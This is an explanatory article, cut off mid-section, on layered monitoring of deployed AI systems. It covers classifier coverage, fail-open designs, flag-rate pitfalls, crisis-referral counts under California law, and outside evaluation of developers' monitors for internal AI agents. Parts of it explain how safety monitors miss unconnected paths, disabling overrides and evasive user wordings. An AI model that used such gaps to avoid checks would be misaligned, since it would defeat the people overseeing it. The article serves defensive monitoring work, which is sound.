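# Layered monitoring of deployed AI systems: status telemetry and sampled quality assessment

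## What the two layers of monitoring measure

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it behaves once people are using it. Operators do this in two broad ways. *Status telemetry* automatically and continuously records whether the system's safety mechanisms are running. A *safety mechanism* is any component meant to prevent or limit harm in a running system, such as a content classifier, a message that refers a user in crisis to a helpline, a permission check or network isolation. In *sampled assessment*, people or language models judge the quality of a statistical sample of real interactions, because reading all of them would cost too much.

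A hypothetical chat assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, and its operator has installed a classifier to check every one. Each day, 1,000 of the conversations (0.1%) contain a *serious fault*, meaning that the outcome is seriously harmful or wrong under the operator's written criteria. Each morning, the operator wants to know whether the classifier ran the day before and whether that day's conversations were good.

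Neither layer's result implies the other's. Suppose the classifier completed its check on all million conversations in a day, so every status record is in order. A thousand of those conversations could still have ended in a serious fault, perhaps because the classifier misjudged them or wasn't built to detect that kind of fault. For example, a classifier for violent content will pass a wrong dose of medicine.

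If the classifier went down for six hours and the service kept running, 250,000 conversations would go unchecked, assuming even traffic over the day. Most would be routine requests, such as for recipes or help with spreadsheets, and the outage would not affect them. Even if the outage doubled the rate of serious faults, a reviewer who read 500 of that day's conversations at random would probably find none. She would have a fair picture of the day's conversations but could not tell from them that the classifier had been down.

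Engineers have long monitored ordinary software for availability, response time and error rates, but these measures don't detect bad answers from a system that is running normally. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) review 94 academic and practitioner sources and describe systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while their accuracy, fairness or safety deteriorates. They call these failures silent because no software error accompanies them.

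### The path of one conversation

The two layers collect data at different points between a user's message and the stored record. The classifier can run before the model, after it, or both. The arithmetic for the example service is based on one check per conversation.

| Step | What happens | Data for status telemetry | Data for sampled assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's message arrives | A count of conversations that need a check | The message, by way of the log |
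| Input check | The classifier scores the message; the service passes it on, blocks it or adds a referral | Whether the check started and finished, its verdict, the time it took | None |
| Model | The model drafts a reply | None about the classifier | Intermediate steps such as tool calls, if the log holds them |
| Output check | The classifier scores the draft | The same facts as at the input check | None |
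| Reply | The service sends the draft or a replacement | Whether the service carried out the verdict | The reply as the user received it, by way of the log |
| Log | The service stores the conversation | Whether the service wrote the record | The pool from which the operator draws the sample |

Status telemetry records four facts about each check: whether the operator had configured it to run, whether the service called it, whether it completed, and whether the service enforced the result. Nobody has to read the conversation to collect these facts. An earlier step can succeed when a later one fails. For example, a call can time out, or a service can send a reply even after a classifier returns a verdict of "block".

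The operator can also use these records to calculate *coverage*, the share of interactions requiring a check for which the mechanism completed one. On the day of the six-hour outage, coverage was 75%. A mechanism can be designed to *fail open*, letting interactions continue unchecked when it breaks down, or to *fail closed*, blocking them. The example service failed open, so the other quarter of the traffic went unchecked and users noticed nothing. If it had failed closed, it would have blocked a quarter of a million conversations, and complaints would probably have exposed the outage even without telemetry. Status records therefore matter most for mechanisms that fail open.

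A useless classifier can still have full coverage, since one that returned "safe" for every message would complete every check. An operator can look for this problem with a *known-answer test*, in which they send a planted input through the live system, already knowing how it should be handled, and see whether the mechanism responds.

Sampled assessment begins with the log. A *judge*, who may be a person or a language model, scores each sampled conversation against written criteria. Judges sometimes miss real problems and sometimes flag sound interactions. *Sensitivity* is the share of real problems that a check flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound interactions that it passes. If a judge with a sensitivity of 90% scored the example service's traffic for a whole day, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 serious faults. If its specificity were 99%, it would also flag 9,990 of the 999,000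 sound conversations. The *flag rate*, meaning the share of checked interactions that a mechanism or judge marks as a problem, would then be about 1.1%. The *base rate*, the true share of interactions with the property in question, is 0.1%. The flag rate is easy to record, but treating it as the rate of harm would overstate harm here by a factor of about eleven.

A judge can assess only what the service logged, so a conversation that was never stored cannot be sampled. For systems that act through tools, logging only the final replies is not enough, because, as Naveed and colleagues note, a correct final response can hide an unsafe action taken to reach it. Neither layer records what the user did after closing the window.

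### Controls and transactions in auditing

Financial auditors make much the same distinction. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies, and its standard *AS 2301* divides an auditor's responses to the risk of misstated accounts into tests of controls and substantive procedures. In a test of controls, the auditor checks a company's safeguards, such as a rule that a second manager must approve every large payment. In a substantive procedure, the auditor examines the accounts and transactions themselves, down to the date, amount and contractual terms of a payment.

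Under the standard, an auditor who wants to know whether a control is effective must test it directly, and may not infer its effectiveness from finding no misstatements. An auditor who finds the controls effective must still perform substantive procedures on every significant account, "regardless of the assessed level of control risk". Effective controls can justify reducing or changing these procedures, but not omitting them. By the same reasoning, a clean sample of conversations from the example service is no evidence that the classifier ran, and the operator must still read conversations even when coverage is 100%.

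One reason the PCAOB gives in the standard is that when a company creates and keeps information only in electronic form, examining transactions may not provide enough evidence on its own, because the reliability of the records depends on the controls over them. This applies particularly well to a sample of logged conversations, whose value depends on the process that writes the log. Status telemetry should therefore monitor that process.

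The parallel is limited because a test of controls covers more than status telemetry. The auditor must also assess whether the control would prevent the error if everyone operated it as prescribed, which coverage figures don't measure. The standard ranks four ways of testing a control by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, observing them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Status records most resemble documents. A known-answer test is closer to performing the control again, which is a reason to expect stronger evidence from it than from log entries reporting success, however many there are.

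Auditors may also do both kinds of work on a single item, which the standard calls a dual-purpose test, as long as the test meets the objectives of both. Similarly, a reviewer at the example service could read a sampled conversation and then look up whether the classifier had finished checking it.

### Where the layers fit in the monitoring of AI

The vocabulary is far less settled for AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the survey in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement of a system after it has entered at least partial working operation, so the term covers both layers.

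The survey team started with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, developed partly by prompting three language models with the papers' abstracts. In April and May 2025 the center held three online workshops: one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 attendees from the NIST AI Consortium, who criticised the draft. Meanwhile, the literature review grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The survey is therefore good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but the team did not measure how well any monitoring method works.

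Rao and colleagues identify six categories, each with a guiding question. They define the categories by what the operator wants to know and don't specify how the operator finds out, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| Category | Guiding question, in short | Layer that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Mainly sampled assessment |
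| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Status telemetry |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality? | Sampled assessment |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Both: records of permission checks and isolation, judgements of misuse in conversations |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Both: records that a required mechanism ran, judgements that replies obey the rules |
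| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Neither, except indirectly |

The pairing of status telemetry with sampled assessment has no standard name, and authors use "telemetry" and "layers" in different senses. Attendees at the NIST workshops thought practitioners neglect "telemetry" as a source of insight into how people use a system. Naveed and colleagues use "layers" to mean parts of the system, such as data preparation, the model and the serving infrastructure, rather than ways of gathering evidence about it.

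Rao and colleagues call best practices, validated methods and common terminology for this work "nascent", and the problems workshop attendees reported support that description. Attendees complained that it is often unclear what to monitor. They lacked high-quality reference data for scoring live output, and they wanted agreed thresholds for when a deviation should trigger a review. Both layers depend on logs, which attendees had trouble keeping across distributed infrastructure. Operational monitoring, the category that best fits status telemetry, made up a comparatively small share of both the workshop statements and the literature. Practitioners may regard it as a solved problem inherited from ordinary software, or they may have neglected it; we cannot tell which from the number of statements.

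Evidence that monitoring works in live use is even scarcer. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present an approach or a tool, nine evaluated monitoring in live production, 24 report offline or controlled evaluations, and 45 offer no formal evaluation. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from practitioner literature and vendors' claims.

Two open questions in the NIST document affect how an operator would set up the layers. One is how often to monitor, and whether to do so on a schedule or in response to particular events. "Does continuous really mean continuous?" one workshop attendee asked. Status telemetry can be nearly continuous, since recording each check takes few resources. The choice is harder for sampled assessment, where the operator of the example service has to decide how many conversations to judge each day and whether an event such as a new model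 version calls for an extra sample.

The other open question is how to balance automated monitoring against monitoring that humans validate. This too is mostly a problem for sampled assessment. Human reviewers cannot keep pace with a service that grows quickly, and attendees asked how human annotation should interact with language models used as judges. Replacing people with a model makes larger samples possible, but somebody then has to establish how often the model is wrong.

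In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up and document a monitoring system that actively collects and analyses performance data throughout each AI system's lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether the AI system still complies with the Act. The article does not specify whether the data should come from status records, judged samples or both. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance, including a template for the monitoring plan. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 72 formally applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety legislation. Until those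 rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, according to a Council of the EU document on the proposal.

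## Status telemetry: how it shows that a safety mechanism is running

The example service's classifier can protect a conversation only if every step succeeds: the operator configures it and deploys the intended version, the service calls it, the classifier finishes in time and returns a verdict, and the service carries out that verdict. Each step has its own signal, but no signal alone proves that the conversation is protected.

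| Fact | Signal | What the signal leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Configured | Configuration fingerprint | That the running program uses these settings, or that they are good ones |
| Deployed in the intended version | Heartbeat with a version number | That any conversation reaches the classifier |
| Called | Call counter | That the service sent the right text, or that the check finished |
| Completed in time | Completion and timeout counters | That the result was usable |
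| Verdict returned | Verdict record | That the verdict was right, or that the service obeyed it |
| Verdict enforced | Enforcement record | What the user received |

A *configuration fingerprint* is a short string that a program computes from a settings file, using a function whose output changes if even one character of the file changes. The operator computes the fingerprint of the approved settings, each server does the same for the settings it holds, and a monitor compares the results. A match rules out an accidental edit, but it does not show that the settings are sensible. If someone approved a threshold so high that the classifier never flags anything, the fingerprints would still match.

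The settings file may also differ from the settings the program is using. Apollo GraphQL's *Data Collected*, a documentation page for ordinary data-routing software, warns that the company's support tool captures the configuration as written, not the one in effect. The tool misses overrides applied through environment variables, which are values passed to a program from outside its settings file. An engineer could switch off a classifier with such an override without changing the fingerprint. Computing the fingerprint from the settings the program has loaded, after any overrides, closes most of this gap.

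A *heartbeat* is a message that each running copy of the classifier sends at a fixed interval, such as every 30 seconds. If the message includes a version number, the operator can spot a server that still runs last month's classifier. But an idle process sends heartbeats too. Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026) describes the same problem with the rules that computer security teams use to detect attacks. The security company Conifers assessed 14,652 such rules among its customers and concluded that 47% of the rules in the average organisation needed attention. Some had conditions that could never be true, and others searched a table that did not contain the events they needed, but all of them still appeared as deployed on a coverage dashboard. Conifers is a vendor in this market. Its 47% also includes rules that are merely duplicated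 or noisy, so the share that could never fire must be smaller.

A *call counter* goes up by one each time the service sends the classifier something to check. Because it depends on real traffic, it exposes a classifier that is healthy but idle. However, it also goes up when the service sends an empty field or only the first page of a long conversation, and it doesn't count requests on paths where the classifier was never connected. On a Microsoft support forum, a user described a content filter that worked when they called the model directly but apparently not when requests went through an agent (software in which a model uses tools to carry out a task). The person answering suspected that the agent path was not enforcing the filter. Although the cause was unconfirmed, the case shows why a successful test on one path is poor evidence about another.

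Since users won't wait indefinitely, the service gives the classifier a time limit, and a *timeout counter* records each call that exceeds it. The operator should count completed checks at the service rather than at the classifier, because the service can't use a late answer. If the limit is 300 milliseconds and the classifier takes 400, the classifier records a completed check even though the service stopped waiting 100 milliseconds earlier.

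A classifier call can finish on time and still return nothing usable. Programmers sometimes write code that turns any error into the default verdict "safe", and the records then look like those of a working classifier that found nothing to flag. Recording "safe", "flagged" and "error" as separate values prevents this confusion. Known-answer tests and sampled assessment address the separate question of whether a "safe" verdict was correct.

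Finally, the component that sends the reply writes an *enforcement record* of what it did with the verdict. This record can be accurate but misleading. For example, Azure OpenAI, a cloud service through which businesses use OpenAI's models, can stream a reply to the user piece by piece as the model writes it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the service keeps sending segments until the filter detects content in a forbidden category. An entry reading "blocked" would be accurate, but the user might already have read half of the reply.

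### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

Operators of a nuclear power plant mistook a record of a command for a record of its effect. On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened automatically to reduce it. Seconds later, the control system cut the power holding the valve open, but the valve stuck open. A light on the control panel still went out, because the designers had wired it to the electrical command rather than to the valve, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours before the staff shut a second valve behind it, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

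The light was only one of several causes. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which should have suggested that the valve was open, but the operators discounted the reading because they thought the valve had been leaking before the accident. They also misread other instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Still, a light wired to the valve itself would have shown them within the first minute that their main assumption, that the valve was closed, was wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required plants to give operators a positive indication of such a valve's state, based on either its position or the flow in the pipe beyond it.

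An AI operator can apply the same remedy to the enforcement record. If the service writes "blocked" when it issues the instruction to block, the entry records only the instruction, as the light did. To measure the effect, the operator needs a record from the last program that handles the reply before it leaves for the user. That program can compute a fingerprint of every reply it sends. If the classifier's verdict was "block" and the fingerprint of the sent reply matches that of the rejected draft, the block failed, even if the service recorded "blocked". The comparison takes little compute and doesn't require anyone to read the conversation. It would miss a reply that the service had altered slightly before sending, so it detects complete failures to enforce better than partial ones.

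### Coverage and its denominator

*Coverage* summarizes much of this chain in one number. It is the number of completed checks divided by the number of eligible interactions, meaning those the mechanism should check.

On an ordinary day at the example service, without an outage, all 1,000,000 conversations are eligible. Of these, 19,000 come through a new voice feature that nobody connected to the classifier. The service calls the classifier for the other 981,000, and 1,000 of those calls time out, leaving 980,000 completed checks.

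Completed ÷ called = 980,000 ÷ 981,000 = 99.9%

Coverage = completed ÷ eligible = 980,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 98.0%

The 99.9% that the engineers who run the classifier would naturally report is a fair measure of how reliably it answers, but it accounts for only 1,000 of the 20,000 unchecked conversations. If serious faults occur in the unchecked conversations at the usual rate of 0.1%, about 20 of them contain one, or possibly more if people use the voice feature for riskier things. The two ratios also lead to different repairs. Eliminating every timeout would raise coverage from 98.0% to 98.1%, while connecting the voice feature would raise it to 99.9% (assuming voice calls rarely time out).

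The denominator has to come from outside the classifier, which cannot count conversations that never reach it. The gateway, the program through which every conversation enters the service, is a good source. Suppose a faulty update makes the service skip the classifier for six hours. The classifier's own ratio of completions to calls stays at 99.9% for the day because both counts shrink together, but coverage measured against the gateway's count falls to 73.5%. An operator therefore needs records from at least two parts of the system, and the literature on monitoring gives little guidance on joining them. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring concentrates on the step where the model produces its output, and that none of their sources covered an entire production system.

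Even an independent count can mislead if the operator compares only totals. Suppose a bug makes the service check 19,000 of the typed conversations twice. The classifier then completes 999,000 checks, and dividing by a million gives 99.9%, although the same 20,000 conversations went unchecked. Automatic retries can cause a similar but smaller error. To avoid these errors, the operator can give each conversation an identifier at the gateway and look for a completed check with the same identifier. The operator can then also list the unchecked conversations and run them through the classifier later if the service logged them.

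The coverage figure also depends on which conversations count as eligible, and that decision can change it more than any engineering work. The operator could raise coverage from 98.0% to 99.9% by declaring voice conversations ineligible, without checking any more conversations. Such exclusions may be legitimate. Microsoft states that the Azure filter doesn't apply to prompts and completions processed by audio models such as Whisper. A business that builds a voice product on one of those models has to decide whether its coverage figure should include the voice traffic. A high percentage means little unless the denominator is defined, which also applies to OpenAI's stated 99.9% monitoring of its internal coding traffic. The safest practice is to publish the exclusions beside the figure, with the number of interactions in each.

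### Failing open and failing closed

Coverage shows how many checks did not complete. When a check does not complete, a service that fails open lets the conversation continue, while one that fails closed blocks it.

If the service in the example failed closed, it would block the 1,000 conversations whose checks timed out, of which on average only one would contain a serious fault. In a six-hour outage, it would block 250,000 conversations. Only about 250 of those would contain a serious fault, and a working classifier would have caught only some of them. An operator of a general chat assistant could therefore reasonably decide to fail open. The case for failing closed is stronger when a single miss does great harm or cannot be undone. For example, a permission check that runs before an AI agent deletes a customer's files should fail closed, because a delay of a few minutes is less harmful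 than a deletion that may be permanent.

Operators can use different rules for different situations. A service can retry the check once, fall back on a simpler filter, or fail open for isolated timeouts but fail closed once an outage has lasted ten minutes. It can also fail closed only on sensitive topics, but it then needs a way to recognise those topics without the classifier.

Ordinary fail-closed logic would also miss the voice path, because it responds only when a call to the classifier fails, and the voice path makes no call. Of the 20,000 unchecked conversations, it would stop the 1,000 that timed out and let through the 19,000 that never called the classifier. To stop these as well, the gateway would have to withhold every reply that lacks a record of a completed check. A path that engineers forgot to connect to the classifier would then break on the day it launched, and they would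 find out at once.

A failure in a closed design tends to attract attention because the service refuses requests and users complain. In April 2026, customers on a Microsoft support forum reported an error message asking them to provide a valid filter policy, and Mohanty (2026), a Microsoft moderator, passed on a workaround to reduce downtime. The service had apparently refused their requests instead of running them unfiltered. The thread leaves the cause unclear, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how Azure handles such errors in general.

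According to Microsoft, Azure's content filter fails open, meaning that a request completes without filtering if the filtering system is down or cannot finish in time. The customer's program then receives HTTP status code 200, the standard web code for success. (A prompt that the filter rejects produces code 400, an error.) In Microsoft's example, the unfiltered reply also has an ordinary finish reason, the same one a filtered reply would have if it reached its maximum length. The unfiltered reply can be identified by an error entry in a part of the response called `content_filter_results`, with the message "The contents are not filtered".

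A program that looked only at the status code would treat the unchecked reply as a normal success, and a dashboard built on status codes would show no problem even if the filter failed completely. Microsoft advises developers to check for the error entry. A program that finds one can withhold the reply, send it to another filter, or deliver it and record that it was not checked. So although Azure fails open, a business that builds on it can still fail closed towards its own users if its developers write the code to do so.

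In Microsoft's example of a reply that passes every filter, the response contains no moderation details. A customer who counts error entries is therefore inferring from the absence of an error that the filter ran. That works as long as every failure produces an entry. If a fault caused the service to skip the filter without writing one, the response would look exactly like one that had passed.

### Alert rules and missing data

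Operators attach alert rules to their signals so that someone learns of a failure and can repair it. A typical rule might call the engineer on duty if coverage over the last five minutes falls below 95%. The example service handles about 3,500 conversations in five minutes. If the classifier stopped completely, coverage over that window would fall from 98% to below 95% in roughly ten seconds, and the alert would follow as soon as the records arrived.

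The same rule would never fire for the voice feature, because a steady 98% is above the threshold. A second rule could compare each day's coverage with the previous week's average and alert on a drop of half a percentage point. It would have fired on the day the voice feature launched, when coverage fell from 99.9% to 98.0%. But if nobody responded, the lower figure would become the new average within a week and the alert would stop. The operator therefore also needs a fixed target, such as 99.5%, and a named person who has to explain any shortfall, because even a good alert rule can fail if nobody is responsible for acting on it. Naveed and colleagues found that tools have largely automated observing systems and detecting problems, while people still do much of the work of configuring monitors, investigating and responding.

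Alert rules that count failures can miss a safety mechanism that has stopped running. Suppose the operator asks for an alert when more than 1% of calls to a classifier time out. If the service stops calling the classifier altogether, there are no timeouts, so no alert is sent. Treating missing telemetry as a fault fixes this. If a heartbeat is due every 30 seconds, the operator can raise an alarm after three are missed. When measuring coverage, the operator can count a check as completed only if there is a record of its completion, so that a missing record lowers the figure. A count of zero classifier calls may just mean that there are no users at four in the morning, but the operator can compare it with the gateway's count to find out.

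If silence is treated as a fault, coverage appears to collapse when the log collector breaks, even if the classifier is still working, and an engineer may be woken for a logging problem. That is probably worth tolerating, because the same logs supply the sample for quality assessment. Help Net Security reports that Conifers found attack-detection rules still running on data sources that had stopped flowing, had changed format or had never been connected. These rules had nothing to detect and raised no alarm about the problem.

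Missing telemetry is harder to interpret when software runs on users' own machines. Niemi, in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, describes how the software company Elastic collects records from two AI agents that its staff use, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Both agents export events such as requests to the model, errors, the success or failure of each tool, and whether the user or an automatic rule approved a tool's use. Claude Code exports these events only if someone switches the export on. A laptop where nobody has done so sends nothing, but neither does a laptop that isn't being used, so the company needs a separate list of installations to know which machines should be reporting. The events also carry sequence numbers, so if a collector receives numbers 41 and 43, event 42 is missing. The numbers don't reveal when an entire session fails to arrive.

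### Small groups inside a large total

A figure of 98% might mean that every kind of conversation has a 2% chance of going unchecked, or that one kind is never checked. Breaking the figure down by product distinguishes the two cases.

| Product | Eligible | Called | Completed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat | 800,000 | 800,000 | 799,200 | 99.9% |
| Mobile app | 181,000 | 181,000 | 180,800 | 99.9% |
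| Voice feature | 19,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All products | 1,000,000 | 981,000 | 980,000 | 98.0% |

Nobody who saw the third row would call this a 2% problem. For people who use the voice feature, the service has no classifier.

Coverage also needs to be broken down by model version, since operators often try out a new version on a small share of traffic. If 1% of conversations go to a new model by a route without the classifier, total coverage falls by only one percentage point, but the unchecked conversations are all with the model the operator knows least about. If 2,000 conversations a day in one language took a route without the classifier, total coverage would fall by 0.2 points, which could be mistaken for the effect of one server running slowly for an afternoon.

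A breakdown by language shows whether the classifier ran on each language and can suggest where its verdicts may be poor. Microsoft states that it trained and tested its Content Safety models specifically in eight languages, including English, German, Japanese and Chinese, and that quality might vary in others. A filter could therefore complete every check on Welsh conversations and still miss much of what it would catch in English. The telemetry would correctly show full coverage for Welsh but would not show these misses. To find them, the operator would have to judge a sample of Welsh conversations, and Microsoft tells customers to do their own testing.

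Five products, twenty languages and three model versions make 300 groups, many with only a handful of conversations a day. In a group of 20 conversations, a single timeout lowers coverage to 95%, so percentage thresholds on all 300 groups would produce many pointless alerts. Operators can instead look for patterns that are very unlikely to occur by chance, such as a group with at least 100 eligible conversations and no completed checks. At the example's usual timeout rate of about one in a thousand, 100 independent timeouts in a row would essentially never happen, so such a group almost certainly has a broken or missing connection. This rule would miss a group that loses half its checks, so operators also need percentage thresholds on the larger groups.

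### Outside checks of coverage claims

A regulator or customer has more reason than the operator to doubt a coverage figure, because the operator decides which interactions are eligible, writes the records and computes the ratio. The operator could be dishonest, but it could also make the same mistake twice. A team that forgot the voice feature when it connected the classifier may well forget it again when it lists the eligible traffic. There is also no common way to measure coverage, so two companies could both report 98% and mean different things. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* lists the lack of widely accepted standards for monitoring tools among the obstacles that NIST identified.

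In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems at the point of use and considers how well each would withstand different adversaries. One of these is the company that deploys the model, which might subvert attestation (technical evidence of what software a machine is running) or lie about which model it has deployed. Fifteen of the mechanisms rest on technology already in commercial production, but Ansari concludes that this readiness holds only if the deploying company cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. A version number in a heartbeat is good evidence for an operator checking its own servers, but an outsider can trust it only about as much as they trust the operator.

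Researchers have begun to propose that outsiders test such claims from inside the company. Their main concern is the AI agents that developers use for their own work, including safety research and model training. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the usual arrangement, in which separate AI models called monitors review transcripts of the agents' actions and flag suspicious activity for people to examine. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) sets out a proposal from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research for evaluating these monitors. The first of its six claims for outside evaluators to test concerns coverage: "Monitors are deployed across all internal deployment contexts." Separate claims address whether the monitors would detect an agent operating outside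 the developer's control and whether the monitors can themselves be trusted. An evaluator could therefore confirm that monitors run everywhere and still find that they would fail to detect such an agent.

This approach comes from Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. A single unmonitored deployment refutes the claim that monitoring runs in all contexts. Confirming that claim requires the independent denominator, a complete list of deployments that doesn't come from the monitoring system. Testing the finished model from outside won't supply that list. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover all deployments.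 Apollo has an interest here because it offers a monitoring product and is working to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument doesn't depend on who does the evaluating.

A 2026 pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

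A single review also goes out of date, because each new product or route can open a gap. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and names the monitoring of internal agents as one of at least three areas to cover. Practice is moving in this direction, but on narrower terms. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo and METR, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had pledged in September. Apollo may publish its conclusions. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. Counts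 of internal traffic could well count as confidential, and readers would then have to trust Apollo instead of OpenAI for the denominator.

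## Checking that a running mechanism works

An outside assessor could confirm that the example service's classifier checked every conversation, but that would not show how much of the prohibited content it caught. Operators often try to measure this with an *activity count*, such as the number of messages blocked or warnings shown. The count takes almost no extra work, since the classifier already records its verdicts. But it depends on what users send as well as on how well the classifier works, and both can change while the total stays the same.

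### How the flag rate can stay level while a classifier gets worse

Some of a classifier's flags are correct and others are mistaken. As a share of all conversations, the correct flags equal the base rate times the sensitivity, and the mistaken ones equal the share of sound conversations times 1 minus the specificity. Adding the two gives the flag rate:

Flag rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

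Suppose 1% of the example service's conversations contain content that the operator prohibits. This category is wider than the serious faults, which occur in 0.1% of conversations. The classifier has a specificity of 99% and, at first, a sensitivity of 90%. Then the base rate doubles to 2% and the sensitivity halves to 45%.

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with prohibited content | 10,000 | 20,000 |
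| Sensitivity | 90% | 45% |
| Prohibited conversations flagged | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Sound conversations flagged by mistake | 9,900 | 9,800 |
| Total flags | 18,900 | 18,800 |
| Prohibited conversations missed | 1,000 | 11,000 |

Eleven times as many prohibited conversations get through, but the number of flags falls by 100, or about half a percent. Nobody would notice a change that small on a dashboard, because chance alone would give the daily total a standard deviation of about 136 if each conversation had an independent 1.89% chance of a flag.

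The two changes may have the same cause. If users find a wording that the classifier doesn't recognise and pass it on, more people will try it and the classifier will catch a smaller share of attempts.

Reviewing the flagged conversations wouldn't expose the problem either, because 47.6% of the flags are correct before the change and 47.9% are correct after it. All the misses are among the conversations that the classifier passed.

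The equation can also be written as (1 − specificity) + base rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The first term is 1% here, so the classifier would flag 10,000 conversations on a day with no prohibited conversations. In the second term, a rise in the base rate can cancel a fall in sensitivity. A program that ignored the text and flagged 1.89% of conversations at random would also produce 18,900 flags a day, but it would miss about 9,800 of the original 10,000 prohibited conversations.

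A flag count still helps an operator notice abrupt changes. If it drops to zero or triples overnight, the classifier or the traffic has changed. A steady count is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines silent failures like this one as those in which the measurement looks the same as it would if the system were healthy and no other signal reveals the difference. In one case it cites, a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. The paper classes 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, but it is a preprint by one researcher, its sample consists of incidents that eventually became public, and one of its failure classes counts as silent by definition. Its more useful contribution is to distinguish failures that no available signal could reveal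 from failures that the operator could detect by adding a measurement. The operator can usually detect the classifier's lost sensitivity, but not by improving the chart of the flag count.

### California's count of crisis referrals

California law requires an activity count for companion chatbots, which are systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The governor approved the law, Senate Bill 243, on 13 October 2025. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026).

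As enacted, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires an operator to maintain a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers the user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm".

From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The law requires only one figure, the number of times the operator "has issued a crisis service provider referral notification" in the preceding calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. Operators must also describe their protocols for handling users' suicidal ideation and for prohibiting chatbot responses about it. The report "shall include only the information listed in subdivision (a)", so operators cannot add an error rate. The Office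 must post data from the reports online.

The count is some evidence that the referral mechanism runs. If a platform with millions of users reported zero referrals, the Office would have good reason to suspect that the notice was broken or had never launched. But the Office can't tell from the count what share of the conversations that needed a referral got one. Suppose users of one platform express suicidal thoughts in 10,000 conversations a year, and users of another do so in 50,000. Each platform shows the notice in 9,000 of those conversations and in 1,000 others by mistake. Both would report 10,000 referrals, although the first missed 1,000 conversations and the second missed 41,000.

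Readers can't tell from the number of notices shown whether users read them or called the hotline, or whether one person received forty. An operator could raise the number by showing the notice to people who don't need it, such as every student who asks about *Hamlet*. A high number could reflect either careful detection or many users in distress.

The law separately requires operators to "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". As the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out, the law offers no guidance on which methods are suitable, so operators may count different things.

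An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, and to submit to regular audits by an independent third party, according to a California Legislature analysis of that version. A count of detections, like a count of referrals, would have omitted the cases an operator failed to detect. Auditors could have measured those misses by testing the mechanism, but the enacted text doesn't require audits.

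Audit requirements have since returned for child safety. On 10 September 2026, the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which replaces the 2025 law's duties towards minors with broader ones, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* lists independent child-safety audits and annual risk assessments among the new duties. How much the audits reveal about missed referrals will depend on whether auditors send test messages or only read the protocol.

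### Running a known-answer test

In a known-answer test, the operator writes the messages and so knows how many the classifier should flag. The operator can therefore check the classifier without knowing what share of real traffic should be flagged.

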